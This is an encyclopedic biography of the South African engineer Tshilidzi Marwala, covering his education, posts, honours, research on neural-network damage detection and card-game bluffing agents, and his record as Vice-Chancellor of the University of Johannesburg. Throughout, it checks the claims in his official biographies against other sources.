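# Tshilidzi Marwala: from engineering researcher to Rector of the United Nations University

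## Education, posts and honours

Tshilidzi Marwala (born 28 July 1971) is a South African engineer and university administrator. He has been Rector of the United Nations University (UNU) since 1 March 2023. UNU is the UN's research and postgraduate teaching organisation, based in Tokyo with institutes in a dozen countries. Marwala trained as a mechanical engineer and in the late 1990s began using neural networks, which are computer models trained on examples, to find damage in structures from their vibrations. He later spent fourteen years at the University of Johannesburg (UJ), the last five as its executive head.

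Most published accounts of Marwala's career repeat his own CVs or similarly worded official biographies. The records of governments, academies and award-givers confirm the general course of his career but correct several details, including the standing of a state honour and the grounds for one academy membership.

### From Venda to Cambridge

Marwala comes from Duthuni, a village in Venda, in the far north of South Africa. In United Nations University's *The Path from Venda*, an interview from early in his time as Rector, he calls his grandmother, who could not read or write, his first engineering teacher. She tested the clay pots she made by knocking on them, and a pot that rang for a long time was a good one. He tells the story decades later, and it may fit his doctoral thesis on faults and vibration a little too neatly, but the physics is sound, because a crack damps the ringing.

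Marwala finished school at Mbilwi Secondary School in 1989. That year he won the National Youth Science Olympiad, which earned him a trip to the London International Youth Science Fortnight. He remembers that it was his first flight and the first time he saw Johannesburg, and that there were protesters outside the South African embassy in Trafalgar Square. The trip gave him the idea of studying abroad. According to the citation for his state honour, on the South African Government's *Tshilidzi Marwala* page, he also visited University College London and Oxford, then chose engineering but found that he had missed the deadline for university entry. He spent 1990 taking A-levels at St John's College in Johannesburg.

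A scholarship from the Educational Opportunities Council then took him to Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. By his own account, he had not heard of the university or the state. The sponsors promised him a plane ticket out, a ticket home, and a third in case somebody in his family died. He also recalls spending six months in Cape Town before leaving; his CVs do not list this period, though it would fit into the first half of 1991. He graduated in mechanical engineering in 1995, magna cum laude, an American grade of distinction. He then went home to a six-month job at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, where he worked on making underground mining drills quieter.

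Marwala then took a master's degree at the University of Pretoria, with a thesis on a method for detecting damage in structures. The government citation dates the degree to 1996, which is too early. In *Tshilidzi Marwala Curriculum Vitae*, a CV from about 2022 on the website of The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), Marwala says he submitted and completed the work in 1997 and graduated in 1998.

Marwala arrived at St John's College, Cambridge, in 1997 without a subject for his doctorate. In the UNU interview he gives two explanations for choosing artificial intelligence. He first describes a long search for the career that would make him most useful to South Africa's development. When asked directly, he says he was sitting next to Nando de Freitas, a fellow doctoral student who later worked at Google DeepMind, and asked what his PhD was about. De Freitas said artificial intelligence, and Marwala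 thought it sounded interesting. "It's as simple as that," he says. He already knew much of the mathematics from statistics and engineering optimisation, and the field looked easier than the alternatives because it required understanding the data but not necessarily the physics.

Both accounts can be true, but they leave out some continuity. Marwala had already written a thesis on damage detection at Pretoria, and his Cambridge thesis, *Fault Identification Using Neural Networks and Vibration Data*, addressed the same kind of problem with a new method, which he had picked up from the next desk.

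Sources disagree about the year of Marwala's doctorate because they date it from different steps. He submitted the thesis in 2000, was examined in 2001 and graduated in 2002. The degree is a PhD in engineering. Descriptions of it as a doctorate "in artificial intelligence" refer to its topic, and the term used for that topic has changed over time. The government's 2004 citation uses "computational intelligence", then a common name for neural networks and related techniques.

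### Posts

The fullest record of Marwala's employment is the University of Johannesburg's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018), which he last updated in December 2018 and which gives start and end dates for nearly every job. The table follows it up to his appointment as Vice-Chancellor and takes later dates from the United Nations University's official biography, *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*.

| Dates | Post | Institution |
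|---|---|---|
| June–December 1995 | Project engineer | Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, South Africa |
| May 2000 – August 2001 | Postdoctoral research associate | Imperial College, London |
| September 2001 – March 2003 | Executive assistant to the technical director | South African Breweries |
| April 2003 – November 2005 | Associate professor | University of the Witwatersrand (Wits), Johannesburg |
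| December 2005 – December 2008 | Full professor | Wits |
| January 2009 – March 2013 | Executive Dean, Faculty of Engineering and the Built Environment | University of Johannesburg |
| April 2013 – May 2017 | Deputy Vice-Chancellor, Research and Internationalization | University of Johannesburg |
| July–December 2017 | Vice-Chancellor designate | University of Johannesburg |
| January 2018 – February 2023 | Vice-Chancellor and Principal | University of Johannesburg |
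| Since 1 March 2023 | Rector, with the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General | United Nations University |

At Imperial College, Marwala worked on a European Union project about multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, and coordinated the work with groups in Eindhoven and Lisbon. He then moved into industry at South African Breweries, where he advised the technical director on technology and strategy and developed what he calls an artificial beer taster. The government's citation also mentions an electronic nose, a device that recognises smells from sensor readings.

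He returned to academic life at Wits in 2003 as an associate professor, one rank below full professor, and head of the control and systems group. He was promoted in December 2005. He also held two named chairs there, one named after its donors, Carl and Emily Fuchs, and the other a state-funded research professorship under the South African Research Chairs Initiative (SARChI). Marwala calls the SARChI post a chair "of Artificial Intelligence" in the opening summary of the TWAS CV, but a chair of systems engineering later in that document and in the CV of 2018. Systems engineering is the older title and the safer one to use.

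As executive dean, Marwala ran the engineering faculty from 2009 until the end of March 2013. The next day he became a deputy vice-chancellor, one of the senior managers under the head of the university, responsible for research and foreign partnerships. Short profiles sometimes mistakenly merge the two jobs and date both to 2013–2017.

In the British tradition, the Vice-Chancellor and Principal is the executive head of the university, equivalent to an American university president, and the Chancellor is a ceremonial figure. Marwala spent the second half of 2017 shadowing his predecessor, Ihron Rensburg, and took over on 1 January 2018. He built his programme around the "fourth industrial revolution", a disputed name for the economic change attributed to AI, robotics and connected devices.

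The Rector is UNU's chief academic and administrative officer and holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General, among the most senior in the UN. Marwala is the seventh Rector and succeeded David Malone of Canada. The Internet Governance Forum's profile *Mr. Tshilidzi Marwala* says the UN chose him through an extensive international search. United Nations University's *UNU Rector* series still showed him as Rector in late September 2026.

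Alongside these jobs he held visiting fellowships at Harvard (2006–2007), Wolfson College, Cambridge (2007–2008) and the University of California, Berkeley (2009). The Harvard (2007) and Columbia (2017) business programmes in his biographies were executive management courses that did not lead to degrees.

### Honours and academy memberships

Marwala's first major honour was the Order of Mapungubwe in Bronze, which he received for contributions to engineering science. Biographies overstate this award more often than his other major honours. The South African Government's official list, *National Orders awards 29 October 2004*, confirms the class and date, and a gazette notice from four days earlier, the Presidency's *Award of the Order of Mapungubwe* (2004), agrees with it. According to the Presidency's *The Order of Mapungubwe*, the order has four classes: platinum, gold, silver and bronze.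 The biologist Sydney Brenner received gold in the same round.

UNU loosely describes the Order of Mapungubwe as "South Africa's highest honour". The National Orders as a group are the state's highest awards, according to SAnews' *The Presidency announces recipients of National Orders* (2024). Mapungubwe is one of several, and bronze is its lowest class. *Gold Medal Winners 2020* (2021), from the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf), adds that Marwala became the order's youngest recipient, at 33. This may well be right, but the order's rules date only from December 2002, so he had few predecessors.

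Marwala gives 2007 as the year of his election to the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf). The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), formerly the Academy of Sciences for the Developing World, elected him to its engineering section in 2010, according to its *Marwala Tshilidzi* page. The African Academy of Sciences lists him as a fellow from 2012. His own CVs list 2013, but the academy's record should prevail.

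UNU's biography lists Marwala as a "Fellow" of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, alongside scientific academies, but the academy also elects people from outside research. Its *Tshilidzi Marwala* entry records him as an International Honorary Member, elected in 2022 under "Educational and Academic Leadership". The academy was honouring him as the head of a university, so his election is weak evidence of his standing as an engineer.

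He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reported that its vice president, Wu Zhaohui, gave him the certificate in Beijing on 25 February 2025, but did not say when he was elected. It was probably in November 2023, because the academy elects foreign members every second year, it chose 30 that month, and Marwala's CV of about 2022 does not list the membership. The University of Texas at Austin's *Jonathan Sessler Elected as Foreign Member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* (2023), about a chemist elected in that round, gives two criteria for membership, a contribution to science and technology in China and high academic standing internationally.

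ASSAf gave Marwala its Science-for-Society Gold Medal in 2020. The academy awards at most two a year, for scientific thinking that benefits society, and Leila Patel, a UJ scholar of social welfare, received the other that year. In its citation, the academy praised Marwala's development and application of AI and his supervision of postgraduates, but gave at least as much space to his work as a communicator, including his efforts to calm public fears about AI. The award is sometimes dated 2021 because the academy handed over the medal itself that year, after a virtual ceremony on 14 October 2020 (ASSAf, *Gold Medal presented to Profs Marwala and Patel*, 2021).

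Marwala received the Hans Carl von Carlowitz Sustainability Award in Chemnitz on 1 November 2024. It is named after a Saxon mining administrator who, worried about vanishing forests, set out the idea of sustainability in a 1713 book on forestry. The Sächsische Hans-Carl-von-Carlowitz-Gesellschaft, a society in Saxony, has given the prizes since 2013 for work on sustainability, conservation and environmental policy. In its invitation, *Sächsische Nachhaltigkeitskonferenz* (2024), the society credits Marwala with research that connects sustainability and AI, and with his part, as UNU Rector, in promoting the UN's 2030 development goals.

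The University of Pretoria, where Marwala took his master's, gave him an honorary doctorate at its southern-hemisphere autumn graduations in 2025, ITWeb (2025) reported. It is the most recent honour covered here. Caucasus University, in Georgia, lists him among its honorary doctors for 2022. Biographies also list honorary doctorates from the University of Venda and Tshwane University of Technology.

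Some of Marwala's other awards are closer to public recognition than to scholarly judgement. He shared the 2023 African Genius Awards with the Congolese gynaecologist Denis Mukwege. According to TimesLIVE's *Prof Tshilidzi Marwala and Dr Denis Mukwege are 2023 African Genius Award* (2023), these awards go to Africans who advance the continent's competitiveness. *New African* magazine named him one of its 100 most influential Africans of 2024. Sources differ on the date of his IT Personality of the Year award. UNU lists it as the 2021 title, from the Institute of IT Professionals South Africa, while the African Academy of Sciences' *AAS Fellow Prof Tshilidzi Marwala Gets Honorary Doctorate* dates it to 2022. The institute may have presented its 2021 prize the following year, but neither source confirms this.

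In his 2018 CV, Marwala claims more than 45 awards. He counts them generously, and the selection printed there includes school and university scholarships and a seat on the jury of a YouTube competition. His rating from South Africa's National Research Foundation is a better guide to how other researchers saw his work, because the foundation grades applicants on the advice of peer reviewers. He held a P, the foundation's President's Award for young researchers of exceptional potential, from 2004 to 2008, then a C ("established") until 2013. From 2014 he held a B ("internationally acclaimed"), which the foundation renewed to the end of 2025. The next grade up, A, is for researchers whom the reviewers regard as world leaders in their field.

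## Research on damage detection and learning machines

For his doctorate at Cambridge, Marwala studied how to find holes in small steel cylinders by tapping them. He returned to this problem for more than a decade, applying several kinds of learning model to it. In the mid-2000s he and his students at Wits also tried such models on very different subjects, including a card game.

### Holes in steel cylinders

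Most tests for cracks cover one place at a time. An inspector using dye, X-rays or heat has to go over the whole structure in detail before declaring it sound, and may still miss a fault deep inside. In *Fault Classification using Pseudomodal Energies and Neuro-fuzzy modelling*, Marwala, Tettey and Chakraverty (2007) give these limitations as the reason for measuring vibration instead, since a knock sets the whole structure moving.

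When struck, an object such as a bell or a clay pot vibrates at a set of natural frequencies, which together make up its sound. At each frequency it bends in a particular pattern, called the mode shape, in which some parts move a long way and others hardly move. The frequencies and mode shapes both depend on how mass and stiffness are spread through the object. A hole removes some of each, so it shifts the frequencies and distorts the mode shapes by amounts that depend on the hole's location. The cylinder experiments relied mostly on frequencies and mode shapes, not on the damping that Marwala's grandmother listened for in her pots.

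Mdlazi, Marwala and colleagues (2007) describe the cylinders and the test in *Principal Component Analysis and Automatic Relevance Determination in Damage Identification*. Each cylinder was about 102 mm across and 101 mm high, with a wall 1.75 mm thick, and stood on bubble wrap so that it vibrated almost as if it were floating. The experimenter struck it with a light hammer at 19 points near the top and bottom edges, while a sensor at one fixed position recorded the acceleration. Turning a sponge inside the cylinder between measurements varied the conditions slightly. Each cylinder had three equal parts, each with or without a hole, which gives eight possible states, from no holes to three.

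The holes were 10 to 15 mm across, which made them easy to see, but they changed the cylinder little. Based on the published dimensions, a 12 mm hole removes about 1.5 g of steel from a cylinder weighing about 450 g. The thickness of the walls varied by about 1%, which is equivalent to about 5 g. A network therefore had to distinguish the changes in vibration caused by holes from the ordinary differences between cylinders, so learning how one intact cylinder vibrates was not enough.

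### The committee of networks

Engineers have to turn a vibration into a list of numbers before a neural network can process it. They can calculate the frequency response function, a curve that gives the strength of the response at each frequency for a given force, or they can also extract the natural frequencies and mode shapes from that curve. The extracted values are compact, but extracting them adds errors, and the method works best for large faults. The curve keeps more of the measurement, including a good deal of noise between the peaks.

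Marwala and Hunt (1999), in *Fault identification using finite element models and neural networks*, trained one network on each kind of data and averaged the two outputs, an arrangement known as a committee of networks. Marwala (2012) acknowledges in *Condition Monitoring Using Computational Intelligence Methods* that the idea came from Michael Perrone and Leon Cooper, who published it in 1993. Marwala and Hugh Hunt, who supervised him at Cambridge, extended it to mechanical structures.

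Averaging helps when the two networks make different mistakes. Suppose both networks' errors have mean zero and variance s², with correlation r between them. The committee's error is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and reduces it by a quarter if r = 0.5. If r = 1, the errors are identical and averaging doesn't help. In the cylinder experiments, r was probably well above zero because both kinds of data came from the same hammer blows.

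The formula also assumes that the networks are equally good. If one has an error variance of 1 and the other of 9, with no correlation, a plain average has a variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the good network alone. Weighting each network in inverse proportion to its mean squared error solves this. The weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance falls to 0.9, slightly better than the good network alone. Marwala sets out this derivation in the 2012 book, but he also argues there that a committee of three is always more reliable than its members. That does not follow, because his formula gives the probability that at least one of the three networks is right, and averaging does not identify which one.

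The 1999 paper tested the committee only on a simulated beam, fixed at one end and divided into five regions. The committee had lower errors than either network alone at every noise level. Weighting the two networks equally worked best, which suggests they were about equally accurate.

In *Damage identification using committee of neural networks*, Marwala (2000) moved from simulations to measurements of ten metal cylinders. He added a third network, trained on wavelet data, which describe how the frequencies in a signal change over time. He found that the method benefited from real measurements, and attributed this to errors that were less correlated than in simulations. The journal received the paper in December 1998, five months before the beam study came out, so the two studies overlapped more than their publication dates suggest. *Probabilistic fault identification using a committee of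 neural networks and vibration data* (2001), another paper on ten cylinders, found the same advantage for a weighted average of two networks.

Later in 2001 Marwala published results from twenty cylinders in *Probabilistic fault identification using vibration data and neural networks*, the most informative paper of the series because its results are mixed. The committees again had lower mean squared errors than their members, but a single network trained on natural frequencies and mode shapes did best at the simpler task of detecting whether a cylinder had any holes. Marwala trained these networks by a Bayesian method, which uses many plausible settings of the weights instead of one, so each answer came with a standard deviation, which is useful to an engineer deciding whether to take a machine out of service.

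The 2012 book gives results for a committee of three networks on 96 test cases. The network trained on the response curve got 87 right, the one trained on frequencies and mode shapes 82, and the wavelet network 75. As expected, the committee did better than its best member, but only slightly, with 90 right. The chapter describes ten cylinders and 120 measurements. Testing on 96 of those would leave very few for training, so the test cases more likely come from the twenty-cylinder data, which has a test set of the same size and make-up.

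The University of Johannesburg's research portal lists 81 Scopus citations for each of the 1999 and 2000 papers, and 27 and 11 for the two from 2001.

### Three classifiers compared at Wits

At Wits, Marwala tried newer methods on the twenty cylinders. In *Fault Classification in Cylinders Using Multi-Layer Perceptrons, Support Vector Machines* (2007), Marwala, Mahola and Chakraverty compared a neural network with two alternatives. Each measurement of a cylinder gave 17 natural frequencies and 17 mode shapes of 19 values each, or 340 numbers in total. They had only 264 measured cases, and a model with more inputs than examples can easily fit chance patterns in the data. So they used principal component analysis to reduce the 340 numbers to 10. This method replaces the original measurements with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible.

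The neural network adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A Gaussian mixture model describes each class separately, as a group of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and assigns a new case to the class whose model makes it most likely. On 96 test cases, the reported accuracy was 88% for the neural network, 94% for the support vector machine and 98% for the mixture model.

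The last figure, 98%, does not match the paper's own table, in which the mixture model classified 92 of 96 cases correctly, or 95.8%. A rate of 98% would require 94. A second measure in the paper, the square root of the product of the success rates for the eight classes, supports the table. Marwala and colleagues report it as 0.95 for the mixture model. That model made errors only in the three-hole class, where it got 35 of 39 cases right, and the square root of 35/39 is 0.95. The mixture model still comes first, but it beats the support vector machine by two cases rather than the four that the 98% figure implies.

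The test set is also uneven. It has 39 cases with no holes, 39 with three holes, and only three for each of the six states in between. A model that recognised only the two large classes would score 78 of 96, or 81%, so the neural network's 88% is less impressive than it looks. A perfect score in a small class means little, because a model that was right half the time would get three out of three one time in eight. The support vector machine and the mixture model had perfect scores in all the small classes and made mistakes only on three-hole cases. Counting every class equally would give them 98.1% and 98.7% and nearly eliminate the difference between them.

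Both models misclassified some three-hole cylinders as having one or two holes, but neither confused damaged cylinders with undamaged ones. This is reassuring for an inspector because, as Mdlazi and colleagues point out, missing a fault can be catastrophic, unlike a false alarm, which only costs money.

The choice of data may matter more than the choice of model. Mdlazi and colleagues gave a neural network different numbers of principal components from the cylinder experiment, and its accuracy rose from 61% with three to 81% with five, 91% with seven and 93% with ten. They also tested a gearbox with deliberately damaged teeth. Recording 256 points per turn gave 97.5% accuracy, while recording 64 gave 61% because the coarser recording lost the high frequencies. These differences are much larger than the gap between the best and worst models at Wits.

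A more serious doubt arises because the experimenters measured each cylinder three times in the same state, moving only the sponge, so many cases are nearly identical. If one such case is in the training data and another is in the test, the test is easier than classifying a new cylinder would be. The problem is clearest in the 2007 neuro-fuzzy study, where Marwala and colleagues combined a neural network with if-then rules and classified 153 of 167 cases correctly. They tested each case on a model trained on all the others, which could include nearly identical ones. One use they had in mind for the cylinder work was checking products on an assembly line. A fair test for that use would include only cylinders left out of the training data entirely.

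### Learning to bluff

In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) set out to show that a program could learn to bluff without anyone telling it to. They used Lerpa, a card game in which each player gets three cards from a 40-card pack with no 8s, 9s or 10s. One suit is trumps and beats the others. Players look at their cards and decide in turn whether to fold, and those who stay in compete for three tricks. In Hurwitz and Marwala's four-player version, each trick wins one chip. A player who stays in and takes no tricks loses three chips, and a player who folds neither wins nor loses.

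The playing programs, or agents, used temporal-difference learning, in which an agent adjusts each prediction towards the next one. If an agent predicts that it will win one chip when it decides to play, and two chips after seeing the first trick, it raises the earlier estimate part of the way towards two. The actual result is known only at the end of the hand, but over many hands it changes the earlier predictions too, back to the one made at the opening decision.

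Before each decision, a neural network estimates the probability of winning three tricks (A), two (B), one (C) or none (D). The expected return in chips is 3A + 2B + C − 3D. For a weak hand with A = 0.1, B = 0.2, C = 0.3 and D = 0.4, the return is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it is better to fold and get zero. If playing would frighten a strong opponent into folding, so that D falls to 0.25 and C rises to 0.45, the return becomes +0.4 with the same cards. Hurwitz and Marwala favour the view that bluffing is an ordinary calculation of odds that includes the other players' reactions.

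Hurwitz and Marwala put one learning agent, AIden, at a table with three players that moved at random. AIden lost chips early on and stopped playing. After forty hands it tried a few more, lost again, and folded from then on. This was sensible on its own estimates, since folding lost no chips, but it meant that AIden could not learn whether it could do better. Hurwitz and Marwala call this cowardice. They could have made AIden choose at random more often, but thought that this would make it too much like its opponents. Instead they forced it to play its first 200 hands, after which it consistently beat the other three. This is the clearest result in the paper, and it illustrates a common difficulty in training programs by reward, which is that an agent stops learning if it settles too early on what seems best.

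The evidence for bluffing is much thinner. It consists of one prearranged hand that four learning agents played over and over. An agent called Randy had three low cards, one of them a trump, but played anyway. Roderick folded with a high trump and an ace. AIden had two high trumps and took all three tricks. After repeated losses Randy began to fold, and Roderick immediately began to play. Hurwitz and Marwala concluded that Randy had been bluffing successfully.

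The hand suggests that Roderick's choice depended on Randy's, and no agent can bluff unless others react to its moves. The cards never changed, so Randy's withdrawal is the obvious explanation for Roderick's switch. But the paper defines a bluff as a move intended to make opponents drop out, and nothing in the hand shows why Randy played. Its network may simply have overestimated weak cards. Randy still lost three chips to AIden with the supposed bluff, and stopped making it after further learning. Repeating the same deal is also a problem because the agents can learn how it ends, whereas a bluff works only when opponents do not know. A better test would have used many different deals and compared Randy's expected return with Roderick in the hand and out of it.

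Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, supply much of what was missing, though for a different game. Leduc Hold'em is a small two-player form of poker in which each player has one private card and both share one public card. The researchers trained two programs against each other for 100,000 games. One learned from rewards, as AIden did. The other used counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that tracks how much better each alternative move would have done. They then recorded another 100,000 games and counted the bluffs using two explicit rules. Under the simpler rule, a bluff is a raise with no pair and a private card below ten, and it succeeds if the opponent folds at once. By this count, 34% of the reward-learner's bluffs succeeded, compared with 36% of the other program's. Under a stricter, statistical rule, the success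 rates were 39% and 37% respectively.

Counting raises on weak cards does not distinguish bluffs from mistakes. The stricter rule comes closer because it also requires the raise to earn more than a passive move would, though Začiragić and colleagues could only approximate this. Hurwitz and Marwala were probably right that programs can learn to bluff without instruction, but the single hand they gave as an example was not enough to show it. Začiragić and colleagues support the claim with success rates over a large number of deals.

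### Students and books

Several of Marwala's students have become prominent in South African science. One of them, Fulufhelo Nelwamondo, went to the same secondary school as Marwala and earned his doctorate at Wits in 2008 with a thesis on estimating missing data. He received the Order of Mapungubwe in Silver in 2017, one class above Marwala's own, and became head of the National Research Foundation in 2021.

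Vukosi Marivate took his master's degree under Marwala at Wits and his doctorate under Michael Littman at Rutgers University in the United States. He is now a professor at the University of Pretoria, where he works on language technology for African languages. He also co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, which supports machine-learning researchers across Africa. In 2026 he too received the order's silver class, and he joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

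Shakir Mohamed, later a researcher at Google DeepMind, was also Marwala's student. Marwala and David Rubin supervised his master's dissertation at Wits, *Dynamic Protein Classification* (Mohamed, 2007). He sorted proteins into families using groups of classifiers that could take in new data as it arrived, an approach related to the committee method. In the dissertation, he thanks his fellow students for the pressure they put on him. They included Nelwamondo and Thando Tettey, a co-author of the neuro-fuzzy cylinder study.

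In the 2012 book, Marwala thanks twelve current and former graduate students for their help, including Nelwamondo, Marivate and Mohamed. The book still deals with machines, namely the cylinders, motor bearings, and the bushings that insulate the connections of electrical transformers. By then, he had already applied the same methods outside engineering. *Militarized Conflict Modeling Using Computational Intelligence* (2011), written with Monica Lagazio, treats disputes between states as a classification problem, rather like the one with the cylinders, and uses measurements of a pair of countries to predict peace or conflict. *Economic Modeling Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2013) applies similar tools to economic data. Claims of this kind are harder to check because researchers cannot repeat a war the way they can repeat a test on a drilled cylinder.

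Marwala and Hurwitz turned from prediction to theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theory* (2017), which examines what happens to ideas such as rational choice when machines make the decisions. Two books from 2024, after Marwala moved to UNU, are closer to his concerns as Rector. *Mechanism Design, Behavioral Science and Artificial Intelligence in International Relations* is about designing rules and incentives between states, and *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers the trade-offs AI regulators face.

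## Leading the University of Johannesburg and advising governments

When Marwala became Vice-Chancellor in January 2018, UJ was already growing quickly, and he had been in charge of its research for about four of the previous five years. By the time he left, it was publishing much more research, had more than twice the reserves, and offered an AI course that thousands of students completed each year. The university attributes most of this to its strategy for the fourth industrial revolution (4IR), but several of the trends began before the strategy.

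### GES 4.0

UJ adopted its Global Excellence and Stature (GES) plan in 2014, under Ihron Rensburg, and used it to pay for postdoctoral fellows and visiting professors, among other things. Marwala's management rewrote the plan in 2018 as GES 4.0, which was meant to make UJ a leader in the 4IR and help other parts of Africa adopt its technologies. In the University of Johannesburg's *2017 Stakeholder Report* (2021), Marwala calls taking the university into the 4IR "of seminal importance". He also sets more concrete aims, including more online degrees, fewer dropouts and over 2,000 units of research a year.

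The University of Johannesburg's *Annual Report* (2023), which covers 2022, puts spending on GES 4.0 at more than R564 million over five years. Of this, R169 million supported postgraduates and postdoctoral fellows. Other money went to digitally equipped classrooms and Wi-Fi on every campus. UJ admitted the first students to its master's degree in AI in 2022, and trainee teachers practised on avatars in a simulated classroom. Some of the examples are older than the strategy, including UJ's best-known 4IR project, which began in 2014 and involves solar power and remotely monitored equipment in the village of Gwakwani.

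Publicity was one of the four parts of GES 4.0, alongside teaching, research and infrastructure. The university advertised itself as a 4IR leader on radio, television and billboards from 2018, and by 2022 about half of the people it surveyed agreed.

The pandemic probably did as much as the strategy to change teaching. Lockdowns forced UJ to teach remotely, and afterwards it kept a mix of online and classroom work for most modules. In 2022, the university's governing Council required vaccination for access to campus. Students had until 30 March to comply or risk losing their registration and accommodation, and those with a medical or religious exemption had to show a negative test every Monday. UJ relaxed the rule in June, when it counted 97.77% of its community as vaccinated. UJ says most staff and students received the policy well, but the vaccination rate is poor evidence of that, because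 refusing could end a student's studies.

### Two courses for every student

Marwala's most distinctive project was to give students of every subject the same two short online courses, one about Africa and one about AI.

African Insights came first, before Marwala became Vice-Chancellor. Students protesting from 2015 had demanded free and "decolonised" education, with more African thought in the curriculum. BusinessLIVE's *UJ to introduce African insight course* (2017) quotes Marwala, then a deputy vice-chancellor, on the need for graduates who understand their own histories in relation to current world affairs. The course has eight units. According to the University of Johannesburg's *African Insights* (2021), it covers the main historical and political concepts of African studies, the voices of women and gay and transgender people, and African ideas about knowledge. The readings include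 work by novelists and poets as well as scholars. Students who entered from 2017 must complete the course before they graduate, according to the University of Johannesburg's *African Insights Module* page.

The AI course also has eight units, described in the University of Johannesburg's brochure *Artificial Intelligence in the 4IR* (2021). The first units cover the history of industrial revolutions and of AI, then the basics of machine learning. Two units survey how businesses and governments use AI, one of them entirely about China. The last three deal with jobs, ethics and the possibility of machines more intelligent than people. The set book is Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. Students work at their own pace, without lectures, and need 50% on multiple-choice tests to pass. They do not have to build or program anything. A pass shows little more than the basic understanding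 the course is meant to give.

Sources disagree on when the course started. The university's notice *UJ introduces two 100% free fully online course (MOOCS) to the public* gives 2019, but the unit that runs the course gives 2020, and UJ also counts completions from that year.

The sources also disagree on whether the AI course was compulsory. *Teach Artificial intelligence to all students*, an opinion piece on the university's website, describes it as compulsory. But Bizcommunity's article on the launch, *UJ introduces a free AI, 4IR course for all students*, reports that students were "encouraged" to take both courses. As late as December 2022, three months before Marwala left, Stuff (2022) quoted him as saying that AI "is being made a compulsory course in all qualifications". Hypertext (2022) also reported this as a plan.

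The completion figures suggest that the AI course was not yet a general requirement. The University of Johannesburg's *Academic Development and Support Annual Report 2022* counts 12,756 completions of the course by the end of that year, and 31,525 of African Insights, which had been running for longer. The AI course averaged about 4,300 completions a year, while UJ was awarding around 9,000 undergraduate qualifications a year. UJ's target for 2022 was only 4,000, which it exceeded, though its documents give the result as both 5,076 and 5,276. Interest held up after Marwala left, and the *Academic Development and Support Annual Report 2023* (2024) puts total AI completions at 17,505.

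In August 2021 UJ opened both courses to the public. ITWeb (2021) reported that they were free, had no entry requirements and offered a digital certificate at the end. The following year UJ certified 500 unemployed young people who took the AI course through a government employment scheme. These figures do not show whether the course helped anyone find work or use AI better. To find out, UJ would have had to follow the people who took it and compare them with similar people who did not.

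### Results from 2017 to 2022

The table compares 2017, the last year before Marwala took over, with 2022, his last full year. The 2017 figures come from the stakeholder report, and the 2022 figures come from the annual report and a summary by the University of Johannesburg (2023). The 2022 figures for research units and qualifications relate to work finished in 2021.

| Measure | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
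| Accredited research units | 1,560 | 2,753 |
| Citations compared with similar institutions | 35% higher | 52% higher |
| Academic staff with doctorates | 47.1% | 57.1% |
| Students enrolled | 50,354 | 51,405 |
| Undergraduate qualifications awarded | 9,791 | 8,878 |
| Postgraduate qualifications awarded | 2,979 | 4,120 |
| Annual operating surplus | R206 million | R367 million |
| Reserves controlled by Council | R1,268 million | R3,163 million |
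| QS World University Rankings | 601–650 | 412 |
| Times Higher Education World University Rankings | 601–800 | 601–800 |
| Academic Ranking of World Universities (Shanghai) | 401–500 | 401–500 |

Research output grew by 76%, or about 12% a year, which is impressive but slower than before. The University of Johannesburg (2021) reported a 19% rise in a single year, from 1,075 units to 1,280, and the next year's total of 1,560 was 22% higher again. Growth averaged 13.1% a year from 2005 to 2021. As Vice-Chancellor, Marwala therefore kept up a long trend but did not start it or speed it up. He also deserves some credit for the earlier growth, because he was then the deputy in charge of research.

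UJ rose from seventh among South African universities for research output in 2015 to fifth in 2017, according to Research Professional News, and to second by the end of his term. It continued to rise after he left, and the University of Johannesburg's *UJ Stakeholder Report 2024* (2026) puts it first, with 3,195 units.

Units measure the quantity of research a university publishes. The government gives one unit for a journal article, half a unit for a conference paper and up to ten for a book. It divides the credit for joint work between universities and pays a subsidy on the total. UJ expected about R351 million for its 2,772 provisional units in 2022, or roughly R127,000 each. Critics say the scheme rewards volume over quality, and the government has warned about journals that publish almost anything for a fee. UJ's citations improved over the same period, which is some evidence that the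 growth did not come only from weak papers.

The citation figures also need some caution, because UJ pays honoraria to distinguished visiting professors, many of them heavily cited, who publish under its name. Council requires the programme to earn back its cost. In 2022, 38 of these professors brought in 102 units, worth about R12.8 million in subsidy. That is less than 4% of the university's output, too little to explain the growth in volume, but a few very highly cited authors can considerably raise the average number of citations.

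UJ climbed about 200 places in the QS table and became second in Africa, but stayed in the same band in the Times Higher Education and Shanghai tables. At the time, QS based half of its score on surveys of academics and employers, so being better known would help a university more in that table than in the others. UJ's publicity campaign may have contributed to its rise, though nobody has shown that it did. In 2022, UJ also came 69th in the world in the Times Higher Education Impact Rankings, which assess work towards the UN's development goals.

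UJ's reserves roughly doubled even after inflation. This growth was unplanned. UJ had budgeted for a deficit of R100 million in 2022 but ended with a surplus of R367 million. Careful management probably helped, but government policy also changed. In December 2017, weeks before Marwala took office, President Jacob Zuma announced free higher education for students from poor and working-class families and more money for universities, and all of South Africa's public universities benefited.

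Undergraduates gained less. The share of modules they passed rose from about 85% to 87.4%, but UJ awarded fewer undergraduate qualifications in 2022 than in 2017 and missed its target by 861. Fewer than half the students on three-year courses finished in three years. UJ suggests the pandemic was partly to blame. The number of international students rose by a third, to 4,462, but this is not comparable with the earlier figure because the university widened its definition in 2021 to include more online students.

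### Solar power

Marwala has named clean energy as one of his legacies at UJ. In November 2022 he wrote on Twitter that solar panels produced 15% of the university's energy, as IOL reported. The true figure is probably less than half that.

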